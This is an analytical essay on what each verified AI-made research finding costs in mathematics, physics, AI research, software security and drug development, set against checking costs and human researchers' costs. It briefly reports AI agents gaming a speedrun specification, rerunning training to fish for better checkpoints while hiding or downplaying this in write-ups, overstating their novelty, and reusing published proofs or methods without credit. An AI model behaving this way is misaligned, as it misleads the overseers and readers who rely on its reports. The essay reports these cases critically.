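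These answers fit the literal definition of a verified novel finding, since the public didn't know them and they passed a check. At $2.37 each, they would be among the cheapest findings in any field, but that figure excludes the contributors' earlier work of choosing the questions, making sure that each had an answer, and doing the calculation that served as the check.

The problems also exclude the most valuable results, because Chandra and colleagues advised contributors to publish anything important instead. They call the problems "turn-the-crank" research, in which known techniques extend an existing result. Supervisors often give such exercises to new graduate students. Some of the answers would be publishable, but none would be a breakthrough.

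Before physicists can calculate anything, they have to build a theory, find a question worth asking about it, and turn that question into a problem they can solve. In the team's experience, agents are weak at these earlier stages. When a problem proves too hard, a good physicist looks for a simpler one that is still interesting, but agents don't switch direction well. When asked for new problems, they dwell on details that physicists find dull. The team could not quantify these impressions, but they fit the fact that agents have yet to make a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics on their own.

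An open calculation is also harder to check than a prepared one. *PHYRD* (2026), another collection of physics problems, stresses that an answer that matches the reference number doesn't prove that the argument behind it is valid. An open calculation has no reference number, so physicists would have to referee the argument itself, which could easily cost more than $2.37.

### AI research with a score to beat

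A computer can often measure success in AI research, but the measurement may not show whether a result is novel. One informal contest is to train a small image-recognition model as fast as possible. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares several models at this task, running each solution 200 times to average out luck. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 improved on an earlier human record mostly by cutting the training from 10.5 passes through the data to between 9 and 9.75, while Claude Fable introduced new ideas. An automatic score would record both as improvements, although only Fable's involved much of a discovery. As the title suggests, Fable also gamed the specification, meaning that it satisfied the letter of the task but not its purpose, so the score alone was not a sufficient check.

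*Camyla* (2026) gives an unusually complete account of the computing time used by a system that designs models to mark out structures in medical images. The system worked through 31 datasets twice, and the 62 experiments took about 5,460 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is an hour's use of one of the processors that run AI models). Experiments that beat an existing baseline took 64.9 GPU-hours on average, and those that failed took 130.3. These averages imply 40 successes, so with failures included, the system used about 137 GPU-hours per success, just over twice the average for successful experiments alone.

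That gap is far smaller than those in mathematics and software security. The system only had to beat a baseline, which it did most of the time, and it stopped searching as soon as it succeeded. It also had two attempts at each dataset. Its 40 successes on 31 datasets must therefore include at least nine repeat successes, which perhaps should not count as separate findings.

The evidence conflicts on whether spending more on each project helps. Yamada and colleagues found a strong correlation between the computing spent on a paper and its score from their automated reviewer. *Scientist World* (2026) compares agents' scores on research tasks with the GPU-hours they used and finds almost no relationship, with a rank correlation of at most 0.22 in either direction, where 1 would be a perfect relationship. The two results are not directly comparable, because Yamada and colleagues deliberately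 gave some searches larger budgets, whereas *Scientist World* compares what the runs happened to use. A run may use more because it is going badly. If extra spending doesn't help, many short projects will give a lower cost per finding than a few long ones.

Some developers don't disclose enough to calculate dollars per finding. *Discovered, Not Designed* (2026), which presents a method for discovering better AI models, withholds its exact computing use because of "policy restrictions". It says only that a full discovery run takes tens, hundreds or thousands of GPU-hours, depending on the task. "Thousands" could mean 2,000 or 9,000, so the cost per finding would be uncertain by a factor of more than four even with a perfect count of findings.

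#### Inventing a training method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a harder task set by Epoch AI. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU-hours, worth thousands of dollars, to invent a new way of improving a model after its initial training. Epoch AI compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method that humans recently invented, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither agent had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access.

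On a generous assessment, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain over the baseline, but it made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared results at similar training times and excluded gains made outside the rules, the figure fell to 15%. Claude Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

None of these results is a novel finding. GPT-5.6 Sol's small gain seems to have come from existing methods, and it doesn't count as a fraction of a discovery just because it was 15% as large as the gain from one. With no successes, the all-attempts cost is undefined. But anyone who trusted the agents' write-ups would have counted two findings.

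The agents overstated both their results and the novelty of those results in their write-ups. Each had rerun nearly identical training runs, which could let random variation make a useless method look better. Claude Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and GPT-5.6 Sol left its own out. Owen and Bye can't tell how much of this was deliberate cheating and how much was confusion. Averaging over 200 runs, as in the image-recognition contest, would expose the problem, but is practical only when a training run is very short and cheap.

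Newer models did better, though they had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by using a method based on a partial version of SDPO without acknowledging it. It still fell short of the original, as did Claude Fable 5 when the researchers gave it the paper. This suggests that agents have trouble both coming up with good ideas and carrying them out.

A full success would not have counted as a novel finding either, because SDPO was already public. Epoch AI used a known method so that it could measure the agents' work against it. The test can show whether agents are getting closer to doing original research, but it can't measure the cost of a novel finding.

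#### Questions without a score

Kirgis and colleagues removed the score altogether. They took research questions from two unpublished papers, one about the personas that language models adopt and the other about detecting when the data fed to a certain kind of model has changed. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days to answer each question, with $3,000 in API credits and additional computing for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers graded the results on a six-point scale, giving one of the agent's papers a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

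The agents handled all the engineering, including hundreds of GPU-hours of experiments. Their main weakness was judgment. They started with promising ideas, similar to those the human authors had first tried, but tested them on small or artificial datasets and soon dropped them. They then spent days refining negative results. Their own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of starting again.

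One agent used just over a third of its API credits and the other about 40%, so the two papers cost roughly $2,200 in API fees, plus the cost of the experiments. Failed runs in the trial on number sequences normally used up their budgets, but an agent with an open-ended question can stop whenever it considers the work finished. Its failures therefore look cheap, even though nobody knows how much more a success would have cost. In a repeat of one project, GPT-5.6 Sol instead spent the full $3,000 in just over two days. It had only a few hundred dollars left when it began writing, and the paper had many of the same faults.

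A looser standard for what counts as a finding would change the ratio. The human authors considered some minor results interesting. For example, earlier work had shown that training a model on harmful answers can make it misbehave in unrelated ways, and one agent found that training on only the style of such answers did not have this effect. The API cost per finding is about $1,100 if each paper contains one result worth counting, and undefined if neither does.

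Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge clear limits to their study. It covers only two questions. The graders had already answered the same questions in their own way, and they knew that an AI had written the papers. Some of the lead researchers are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. The team couldn't test Claude Fable 5 properly because Anthropic had restricted its abilities in AI research, and stronger models have come out since. But the low grades are hard to attribute to bias alone, since both papers also broke the conference's page limit and were difficult to read.

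Understanding the agents' failures took far more human effort than producing them. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a summary of the project, reports that the team spent over a hundred hours on the agents' logs.

### When experiments cost more than the model

API fees made up most of the cost of the early AI-written papers, but *The AI Scientist* predicted that this might change in other fields. It already has in computational materials science. *MatHarness* (2026) describes a system that plans and writes up studies of materials, using simulations that calculate a material's properties from the behaviour of its electrons. The simulations took about 970 GPU-hours. The team estimates from the price of individual calls that language-model use cost far less, though it kept no central record of that use.

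If a GPU-hour rents for $1 to $3, the simulations cost roughly $1,000 to $3,000. Halving the price of the language model would hardly change that total. A better model could still lower it by choosing simulations more carefully, because only 58 of the 191 runs appeared in the reported results. Most of the others were restarts or tests of whether the settings were accurate enough.

The cost per finding can leave out physical experiments entirely when an AI system starts with finished data. For one of the results that Kosmos reproduced, researchers had activated certain neurons in mice to cool their brains, which protected the brains from injury. They then measured the chemicals in the brain tissue. Kosmos received these measurements and reached the researchers' main conclusion, that the cooled brains were recycling the building blocks of DNA and RNA. Its estimates for the 15 most important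 chemicals were almost identical to theirs.

Kosmos then tried to rule out that the brains were also making these building blocks from scratch. The data couldn't settle this because they showed the amount of each chemical but not how fast it was being made. Finding out would take a new experiment with measurements over time. A computing bill for the run leaves out the cost of the mice that supplied the data and of those the new experiment would need.

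Drug development has the largest costs of this kind. Rentosertib, a drug that Insilico Medicine found with the help of AI, is now in Phase 3 trials, the large patient studies that usually come before a decision on approval. The company has already paid for the computing that helped find the molecule. It still has to manufacture the drug, pay hospitals to treat and monitor patients, and wait for the results, and cheaper language models do little to reduce these costs. If, for example, the AI search had cost $1 million and all the later work $99 million, making the search free would lower the total cost of the drug by 1%.

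AI could reduce the larger part of the cost by proposing drugs that fail less often. That saving would appear only years later, when a larger share of drugs passed trials, so the cost per proposed molecule would not include it. An all-attempts cost per working drug has to include the trials of drugs that failed.

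## What it costs to check a finding

Drug trials are an extreme case of a general rule: someone has to pay for checking the candidates that fail as well as the ones that succeed. Adding this cost to the ratio gives:

cost per verified finding = (search cost per candidate + checking cost per candidate) ÷ share of candidates that survive

The search cost per candidate includes runs that produced nothing at all.

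Suppose a system spends $100 on computing for each candidate finding, an expert charges $900 to check it, and one candidate in ten passes. Each verified finding then costs ($100 + $900) ÷ 0.1, or $10,000. If computing becomes ten times cheaper, the cost falls only to $9,100, and even free computing would leave it at $9,000. If the cheaper system is also slightly less accurate and only 8% of its candidates pass, the cost rises to $11,375.

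Accuracy can therefore matter much more than the price of computing. The formula is also easy to abuse, because a careless check costs less and lets more candidates through. Both effects lower the measured cost per finding without adding any true findings.

### Proof checkers

Running a proof checker is cheap. Epoch AI used Comparator, a program from the organisation that develops Lean, for its Erdős problems. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, Comparator compiles each submission in isolation, compares its statement with a trusted copy, and replays the proof through Lean's kernel, the core program that decides whether a step is valid. It rejects proofs that redefine a term to make the conjecture trivially true or leave a step unproved behind a placeholder. Even a very long proof can be checked quickly. In November 2026, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude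 and written in 17 million lines of Lean, and the Lean community certified it the next day.

Writing the formal proof can be far more work. The disproof of the unit distance conjecture grew from 18 pages to 1.2 million lines of Lean, or about 67,000 lines per page. Epoch AI attributes most of this to a deep theorem that Lean's library lacked. The paper could cite the theorem, but the Lean version had to derive it from first principles. The theorem's proof takes over 100 pages even in prose and relies on class field theory, a branch of number theory.

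The code is public in plby's *Erdos90*, but it does not include a cost figure. Charging the full cost to one finding would be unfair anyway, because later proofs can reuse the formal theorem.

AI is quickly reducing the cost of formalization. To formalize the mathematician Maryna Viazovska's proofs, people set out to translate every term, definition and theorem the proofs referred to, and divided the work into small tasks for volunteers, according to Scientific American. Tao and Alex Kontorovich spent 18 months on a formal proof of the strong prime number theorem before a program from the start-up Math, Inc. finished it in three weeks in 2025. In 2026 Claude formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, mostly on its own. Anthropic says the formal proof has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems.

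Formalization is still hard to budget for. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) points out that nobody can predict how much effort it will take to formalize the solution to an open problem without knowing what the solution will rely on.

### Misformalization

A proof checker can also verify a proof of the wrong statement if the problem was misformalized, meaning that its formal version differs from the intended one.

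The unit distance problem has an unusually clear trap of this kind. If a programmer describes points in the plane as pairs of numbers, Lean's library by default takes the distance between two points to be the larger of the horizontal and vertical gaps, not the straight-line distance. With that distance, the conjecture is easy to refute. If half of the *n* points lie on a short vertical segment and the other half lie on a parallel segment one unit to the right, every point on one segment is exactly 1 away from every point on the other. This gives *n*²/4 pairs, far more than Erdős's conjecture allows. Lean would accept this proof, which is correct but uses the wrong distance. *Erdős's unit-distance conjecture is false* avoids this problem by specifying ordinary Euclidean distance.

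People can catch such mistakes without reading the whole proof. For *erdos-unit-distance-comparator*, which checks a weaker version of the unit distance result, a person has to read only the file that defines the count and states the theorem. For OpenAI's ten August results, noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* notes that a reader checking the translation has twelve statements to read instead of 249 pages. OpenAI's files gave the review status as "agent-reviewed", so human review had yet to begin.

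Even a short statement can be hard to check, because the reader has to know both Lean and the field. Bloom reviewed all 18 statements that Epoch AI's software had translated for FrontierMath Erdős. The conjectures from the encyclopedia of number sequences had no such review, and enthusiasts found errors in them within hours.

OpenAI's October release shows the problem on a larger scale. About 42% of its 722 manuscripts, which covered 372 open problems, came with Lean proofs. Four days after the release, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) wrote in *On mass-produced math* that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Several mathematicians found the match inconsistent, according to Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), which summarises a report in The Verge.

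Checking programs written for a single problem can also reject correct answers. In July 2026 Epoch AI withdrew two of its Open Problems because their checkers "would not detect correct solutions with high enough fidelity" (quoted in Adamczewski and Bloom). Rejecting correct answers makes findings look more expensive than they are.

### Thirty referees for two days

A proof in prose needs human readers to check it, and the best public record of that checking comes from First Proof. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the project's second round, in June 2026, in which 30 specialists graded 39 solutions by four AI systems to ten problems. Two or three referees graded each solution without knowing which system had written it. On seven of the problems, at least one solution passed, meaning that it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions.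 The organisers counted a mathematical error as minor if the referee would trust a specialist to fix it without another review.

Abouzaid and colleagues give the computing costs to the dollar, for a total of $9,116. They don't give the referees' hours, and they describe the payment only as "modest research funding". The referees met for two days. If each worked eight hours a day, they spent 480 hours in total, or about 12 hours per solution and 69 hours per problem that passed. Checking therefore cost more than computing if an hour of a referee's time was worth more than $19. For OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, the threshold was only about $1 an hour, because the computing cost $117 and the refereeing took some 120 hours. These estimates leave out the organisers' work.

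The solutions were slow to read partly because the systems tended to explain routine steps in meticulous detail and gloss over the hardest ones, sometimes by citing papers that didn't contain the claimed result. Moskowitz reports in *First Proof’s second batch of math problems test AI* that some correct answers took a mathematician hours to decipher, and quotes Abouzaid on "how hard it is to check these solutions".

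Using fewer referees would be cheaper but riskier. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) turned the graded solutions into a test for automatic checkers. It dropped the solutions of one error-prone system, then kept only those on which the referees agreed. Only 16 of about 30 remained, so a single expert's opinion would have been an unreliable basis for many of the verdicts.

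The developer's opinion isn't a safe substitute either. In the first round, in February 2026, OpenAI initially believed its model's answer to the second problem was probably right, but changed its mind after reading the official commentary and analysis by outsiders (OpenAI, *Our First Proof submissions*, 2026).

#### Credit for earlier work

The referees found missing or wrong citations in more than half of the 39 solutions. The worst case was a problem by the geometer Richard Schwartz that resembled one he had already solved in print. Three systems solved it by adapting his published proof, even reusing the labels in its diagrams, and none properly credited it. Abouzaid and colleagues say that a human author would have been accused of plagiarism.

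Lean can't detect novelty, so it would not have identified Schwartz's argument. The few people who know the literature are best able to recognise it, and their time is the scarcest part of the process.

#### The October round

First Proof's third round was similar to the invented example. Computing was much cheaper, but the amount of human work stayed the same, with 30 reviewers again meeting for two days.

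| System | Computing, June | Correct, June | Computing, October | Correct, October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's model | $117 | 5 of 10 | $36 | 7 of 10 |
| ProofCouncil | $3,186 | 7 of 10 | $1,888 | 9 of 10 |

ProofCouncil is an academic scaffold that mainly uses OpenAI's models. For OpenAI's model alone, the computing cost per correct answer fell from about $23 to $5. Reviewers also had to read 1.4 of its solutions for each correct one, down from 2. At 12 hours per solution, that would save about seven hours of an expert's time, which is worth far more than the $18 saved on computing. The better model therefore lowered the cost of checking per correct answer by being right more often.

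The comparison is rough. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, warns against combining the two rounds into one success rate, because both the problems and the scoring changed.

### Software maintainers

Checking a software flaw often involves reproducing it, judging how serious it is, and writing a fix that doesn't break anything else. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic's outside reviewers did some of this work and confirmed about nine in ten serious reports, so false alarms add only about 10% to the cost of each valid report.

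In November 2026 VulnCheck reviewed Anthropic's public ledger and counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. Only about 4% of the total had therefore been fixed, which is the stage that protects users. Counting only fixed flaws would make the cost per finding about 23 times as high as counting every report. An unfixed flaw can still be real, and the share fixed will rise if maintainers work through the backlog, but a faster search would only add to that backlog.

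The curl project had the opposite problem, with many reports and few real flaws. Its bounty programme opened in 2019 and paid over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, or roughly $1,150 each. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, reported that the share of submissions identifying real flaws had fallen from more than 15% to below 5% in 2025. Many of the invalid reports were plausible-looking text from language models. The programme closed at the end of January 2026.

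Stenberg also gave a rare estimate of the time involved. Each report took three or four people half an hour to three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 hours of work in total. If 15% of reports are real, the team spends 10 to 80 hours per real flaw, and if 5% are real, it spends 30 to 240. Even 30 hours of a security engineer's time probably costs more than the average bounty. A measure based only on payouts would have shown a stable price of about $1,150 per flaw while the full cost roughly tripled.

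### Whether people set a floor

If people have to check every candidate, the cost per verified finding can't fall below the cost of their time per candidate divided by the survival share, however cheap the search becomes. *The Industrialization of Noise* (DeMillo and Lipton, 2026) makes a broader version of this argument about mathematics. In 1979, DeMillo, Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem by reading, criticising and reusing it, which depends on limited human attention. DeMillo and Lipton now call OpenAI's October release "industrial pollution" because it floods that process with manuscripts nobody has examined.

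The numbers partly support them. If each of the 722 manuscripts took as long to referee as a First Proof solution, checking them all would take about 8,700 hours, or more than four years of full-time work by one person. That is probably too low, since First Proof solutions ran to at most 12 pages and one of OpenAI's papers has 199. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly $100 to $1,000 of computing per result, and OpenAI's model attempted about 4,000 problems. If each attempt cost that much, the search cost $400,000 to $4 million. Checking would cost more than the search if an expert's time were worth more than about $45 an hour at the low end of that range, or $460 an hour at the high end.

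Not every manuscript needs a full reading. For the roughly 300 with Lean proofs, people have to compare the formal statement with the paper, which is much less work than checking 20 or 200 pages of argument. AI can screen the rest. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) tests two ways of doing this on 94 solutions to First Proof problems, 59 of which were invalid. In one, a model votes 15 times on whether to reject a whole solution. In the other, it proposes specific errors and votes 15 times on whether each one is substantial. The second method gives experts specific errors to check, which they can usually confirm faster than a bare verdict.

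An imperfect screen can still save experts a lot of work. Without one, they would read 2.7 of those 94 solutions for every valid one. If a screen caught 80% of the invalid solutions and wrongly discarded 10% of the valid ones, they would read only 1.4. Losing those valid solutions would raise the search cost per finding by 11%, which is worthwhile wherever reading costs more than computing.

The main doubt is whether AI reviewers miss the same errors as AI solvers, as Jenne and colleagues warned about OpenConjecture. This doubt partly applies to *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, because GPT-6 Astra, not a person, audited the proposed errors.

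Checking therefore sets a minimum cost per finding, but that minimum can change. In mathematics that people can state in Lean, it is already falling towards the cost of reading a short statement and searching the literature for earlier proofs. It is much harder to lower where a check requires a maintainer's decision or a laboratory replication.

DeMillo and Lipton would rightly object that a certificate doesn't give anyone an understanding of the proof, but understanding is a stricter requirement than verification. If a result counts only after human mathematicians have absorbed it, their attention will limit the count. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, expects mathematicians who understood the new ideas to find many further uses for them, so the slower work of understanding proofs has value that a count of verified proofs leaves out.

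### Who pays for the checking

Dollars per finding looks lowest when whoever produces the findings leaves the checking to others. OpenAI paid for the computing behind the October release, but mathematicians did much of the reading, and they have no dedicated budget for it. Within days, they had found problems, and OpenAI had withdrawn three papers over a sign error and repaired 14 others, although Leech and colleagues note that repairs are normal in research at this level. According to Signal Desk's summary, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London said readers can read work that may be wrong, wait for someone else to read it, or wait for a formal proof.

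The Association for Human Mathematics objected that "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." Aaronson finds this unconvincing and imagines Hardy making the same complaint to Ramanujan, whose unsolicited results turned out to be extraordinary. The comparison works for the value of the results but not for their volume, because Hardy received letters from one man and could decide how much time to give them.

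Free checking also encourages people to submit findings that are unlikely to be right. At curl, where the average bounty was $1,150, someone who spent a dollar generating a report could expect to profit even if it had only one chance in a thousand of being right. Checking a thousand such reports would take the maintainers at least 1,500 hours, but submitters had no reason to care because they didn't pay for that time.

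Some projects have shifted part of the cost of checking back to those who produce the findings. OpenAI has promised to fund workshops on its results, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have donated to First Proof, which uses the money to create problems and assess solutions. In its October round, First Proof also began giving negative scores for wrong answers and zero for blank ones, which penalizes systems for using referees' time on wrong answers. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) shows that Anthropic's entry left some problems unanswered.

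The curl project removed the reward instead, but it went on disclosing real flaws in the months that followed.

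## What human researchers cost for comparable findings

Whether a price per finding is high or low depends on what it would cost people to produce the same result. Researchers draw their salaries whether or not they discover anything, so their cost per finding has to be estimated. The usual methods give estimates from about $1,000 to more than $2 million, partly because they count different things.

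### Expert time

For the pilot version of its Open Problems, Epoch AI asked the contributing mathematicians to guess how long the mathematician best placed to solve their problem would have to work, full time, to have a 50% chance of solving it. The guesses ranged from 1–4 weeks to 3–10 years.

One of the 14 pilot problems was to construct large hypergraphs that avoid a certain pattern. A hypergraph is a network where a single link can join more than two points. In Epoch AI's *A Ramsey-style Problem on Hypergraphs*, the contributor, Will Brian, guesses that an expert would need one to three months to solve it.

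US mathematicians earned an average of $129,260 in May 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026). Their employers also pay for benefits, buildings and administration. Carnegie Mellon University's *Facilities and Administrative (F&A), Fringe and Other Rates* puts benefits at 25.6% of pay and adds 53% to the cost of federally funded work on campus:

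$129,260 × 1.256 × 1.53 ≈ $248,000 a year

| Problem | Estimated time | Cost at $248,000 a year |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest estimate | 1–4 weeks | $4,800–$19,000 |
| Hypergraphs | 1–3 months | $21,000–$62,000 |
| Longest estimate | 3–10 years | $745,000–$2.5 million |

The top of the range is about 500 times the bottom, and differences in pay widen it. In 2024 the lowest-paid tenth of mathematicians earned less than $63,430 and the highest-paid tenth more than $187,660, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Mathematicians and Statisticians*. At those salaries, solving the hypergraph problem could cost from $10,000 to $90,000.

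These sums pay for only a 50% chance of a solution. If each expert who failed were replaced by an equally good one who started over with the same odds, the average cost of a solution would be twice as high, or $41,000 to $124,000 for the hypergraph problem at average pay.

GPT-5.4 Pro solved the problem in 2026, and the standard GPT-5.4 then solved it in two of four attempts. Epoch AI's test rules, published in July, limit each attempt to one million output tokens, which cost about $50 at GPT-6 Astra's prices. Even if input tokens doubled that cost, two attempts would cost about $200, less than 1% of the human estimate.

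That comparison is biased in favour of AI, because it uses a problem that AI is known to have solved. Three slightly older models failed in all four of their attempts. Epoch AI removed the hypergraph problem from the collection at the end of July because, in hindsight, it wasn't notable enough. Both prices are therefore for a fairly minor result.

The contributors warned that their guesses might be no better than noise. One Open Problem was to find a polynomial whose symmetries form the Mathieu group M23. Epoch AI's *Inverse Galois* gives an estimate of three to 12 months for solving it and reports that five to ten mathematicians had made serious attempts. If each of them had been ideally placed and had worked for the estimated time, the chance of them all failing would have been about 3% at most. Yet *Every sporadic simple group is a Galois group over Q* (Jackson, 2026) reports that every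 attempt failed for nearly four decades. Either those attempts were much shorter than the estimated time or the estimate was too low.

A team solved the M23 problem in August 2026 with the help of AI. Epoch AI quotes one author as saying it would be "practically impossible to draw a sharp line" between the human and AI reasoning. Even a full account of the team's spending wouldn't show what the result would have cost human researchers working without AI.

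Daniel Litt doubts that solving time is a good measure of difficulty. In Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, he points out that the best students have about an hour and a half per problem at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Many professional mathematicians would take longer, because they would try things out and wouldn't feel the pressure of a contest. A time estimate therefore partly measures motivation and working habits.

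### Grants per paper

*Financial costs and personal consequences of research misconduct resulting in retracted publications* uses grant records to estimate how much grant money went into papers supported by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of biomedical research in the United States. The researchers divided the value of each grant by the number of papers linked to it, then added up the shares for all the grants that a paper cited. The median was $239,381 per paper, after adjusting for inflation. All these papers had been retracted for misconduct, so their costs may not be typical.

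A rough check gives a similar figure. *Indirect costs and scientific impact at NIMH* covers 5,143 mental health projects worth $9.85 billion, averaging $1.9 million each. *Assessing the quality of studies funded by the Israel National Institute* cites a study of 4,451 other NIH grants, which led to an average of 12.4 papers each. Dividing the first average by the second gives about $154,000 per paper, although the two sets of grants differed in size and type.

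Studies can also differ in whether they include overheads. According to *The NIH must reduce disparities in funding to maximize its return*, each dollar of direct costs corresponds to about $1.50 in total costs, so a cost per paper based only on direct costs would be about a third too low. Vincent Larivière, who studies scientific publishing, told Canadian parliamentarians that papers cost more at large universities, but cautioned that small universities may benefit from the large ones' work (openparliament.ca).

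A paper is also not the same as a finding, and some projects never lead to a paper. Of 364 health-policy projects that the Israeli institute funded, 37% produced no peer-reviewed publication.

In mathematics, grants are a worse guide to cost because universities pay for much of the research through salaries. Suppose a professor costs $248,000 a year, spends half the time on research and publishes two papers a year. Each paper costs $62,000, even if the professor has no grant.

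### The cost of one more result

Dividing total spending by total papers gives the average cost of a paper, but a funder with more money to spend needs the marginal cost, the cost of one more paper. If a laboratory spends $1 million a year and publishes five papers, the average cost is $200,000. If another $500,000 leads to one more paper, the marginal cost is $500,000, although the average rises only to $250,000.

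*The Effects of Research & Development Funding on Scientific Productivity* describes how the economists Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren measured the effect of NIH grants by comparing applicants just above and just below the funding cutoff. They found that a grant of about $1.7 million led to only one additional paper over the next five years. That cost is 7 to 11 times the average costs above.

The $1.7 million also isn't what another paper costs society. Jacob and Lefgren suggest that researchers who miss out on an NIH grant often find money elsewhere and do the work anyway. A British study of awards to medical researchers, *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes*, found no significant effect on the number of publications, though the winners later attracted more research income.

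Laboratories with more money may even publish fewer papers. According to *Research groups*, Jeremy Berg, a former director at the NIH, found that the number of papers per laboratory rose with funding up to about $750,000 a year and then fell. Berg compared different laboratories, so this doesn't prove that giving one laboratory more money would reduce its output.

AI has a marginal cost too. When Adamczewski's models tried to settle conjectures about number sequences, the extra solutions gained by raising the spending cap cost more than twice the average price. Someone deciding whether to spend the next $100,000 on AI or on people should compare marginal costs, but most published figures for both are averages.

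### Bounties and audits

Software security findings have something closer to a market price. The curl project paid about $1,150 per confirmed flaw. Microsoft reported paying $17 million for 1,469 eligible reports in the year to June 2025, or about $11,600 each. The tenfold difference probably comes more from the buyers than from the work. Microsoft has far more money than a small open-source project, and it must compete with others who would pay for flaws in its products.

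A bounty doesn't cover the work of people who found nothing. Suppose ten people each spend 40 hours searching curl and one of them finds a flaw. The project pays $1,150 for 400 hours of work, or less than $3 an hour. US information security analysts earn an average of $63.71 an hour, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, so the same search by salaried staff would cost over $25,000 in wages alone.

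Bounties can stay well below the cost of the search because some people hunt for flaws for practice, reputation or fun, and others live in countries where $1,150 goes much further. If people did it only to make a living, many would give up unless bounties rose to cover their failed searches.

An audit fee covers unsuccessful searches as well as successful ones, because the client pays a security firm for its time whether or not it finds anything. If a $40,000 audit finds eight flaws, each costs $5,000. A second audit of the same code might cost as much and find only two, at $20,000 each. The audit fee per flaw is therefore a better match than a bug bounty for the all-attempts cost of an AI search, provided that the code has had similar scrutiny beforehand. DARPA compared its computing cost of $152 per competition task with bug bounties, which are rewards and don't measure the cost of human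 searching.

### What a salary pays for

Tsoukalas and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported AlphaProof Nexus's costs in dollars to show how expensive the work would be to repeat and to compare versions that divide their computing between different models. They "do not intend USD as a comparison of AI and human mathematical labor."

They are right to be cautious, because their figures leave out the search for solvable problems and the work of the people involved. But research funders still have to divide their budgets between people and computing. A comparison can help them if it covers the same task and counts the same kinds of cost for both.

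A university salary also pays for teaching, training students and deciding which questions to study. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, describes human understanding as the real product of mathematical work and calls theorems and proofs its "residue". Bessis, in *The fall of the theorem economy*, similarly distinguishes "official math", the formal system of theorems, from "secret math", the mental techniques people use to make sense of it.

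Henry Yuen spent a couple of years in graduate school on a problem about two-player quantum games that OpenAI's model later solved. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, Yuen reports having learned a lot of mathematics from the struggle and gained the confidence to solve hard problems, and wouldn't trade the experience. Spending a few hundred dollars on computing can produce the theorem, but it doesn't give a mathematician that training.

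Teaching is fairly easy to separate from research, and the expert-time estimates already exclude it because they are based on full-time work on one problem. Understanding is much harder to separate because researchers gain it during the same hours they spend on the proof. A funder who values that understanding could subtract its worth from the human cost, which would make human researchers look cheaper, but it has no standard price.

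Posing questions sometimes costs money. Epoch AI's main expense for Open Problems is paying mathematicians, because writing the problems and the programs that check answers takes a lot of labour. A mathematician's salary usually covers both posing a question and answering it, so comparing it with a computing bill, which covers only the answering, makes AI look cheaper than it is.

### Problems that few people had tried

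A problem that nobody has seriously worked on has no human cost for comparison. A problem may stay open for 30 years because it is hard or because nobody cares about it. Mowshowitz quotes a mathematics insider's joke that AI progress looks alarming in other people's fields, but in your own field it often means that AI has beaten "dan", the only person who seriously tried the problem in the last decade.

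A partial remedy is to record how much effort people have put into a problem before AI attempts it. In Epoch AI's pilot set, the number of mathematicians who had seriously attempted a problem ranged from 2–4 to 50–100. For the hypergraph problem it was 5–10. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that Brian and Paul Larson posed that problem in 2019 and failed to solve it then and in several later attempts. The human all-attempts cost should include those failures, but nobody recorded the hours spent on them.

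AI's cost advantage may also be smallest on the problems people have worked on most. AI solved the little-studied number-sequence conjectures far more cheaply than the Erdős problems that mathematicians had worked hard on. Comparing the human cost of solving a famous problem with the AI cost of solving a neglected one would greatly overstate AI's advantage.

### What the same money would buy from mathematicians

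After OpenAI announced its ten results in August, the forecaster Nate Silver asked how they compared with what human mathematicians would have achieved with the same resources and strong incentives to focus on proofs. He noted that there aren't many working mathematicians and that most have teaching duties. AI companies may therefore account for a fairly large share of the money recently spent on proving theorems.

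Whether mathematicians could produce comparable results for the same money depends heavily on the budget. At $248,000 a year, the $2,000 that OpenAI stated would pay a mathematician for about two days. Failed attempts might have raised the total to $200,000, which would pay for about ten months. Nobody could expect ten major results in either period. But the $15 million that OpenAI's September project would have cost at API prices could pay for 60 years of a mathematician's time, enough for a serious research programme.

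Mowshowitz doubts that extra money would achieve much in the short term unless mathematicians spent it on computing, because they are already highly motivated, the best are much more productive than the rest, and training new ones takes years. Funders could persuade some talented people to stay in academia or direct mathematicians towards particular problems, but those who changed fields might need years to make progress.

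Employment figures fit this view. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted only about 2,400 jobs for mathematicians in 2024, half of them in the federal government. More people than that do mathematical research, because the Bureau classes most professors as teachers. Even so, a sudden rise in funding would probably raise salaries before it produced many more researchers. The marginal cost of a human proof would then be higher than current salaries suggest.

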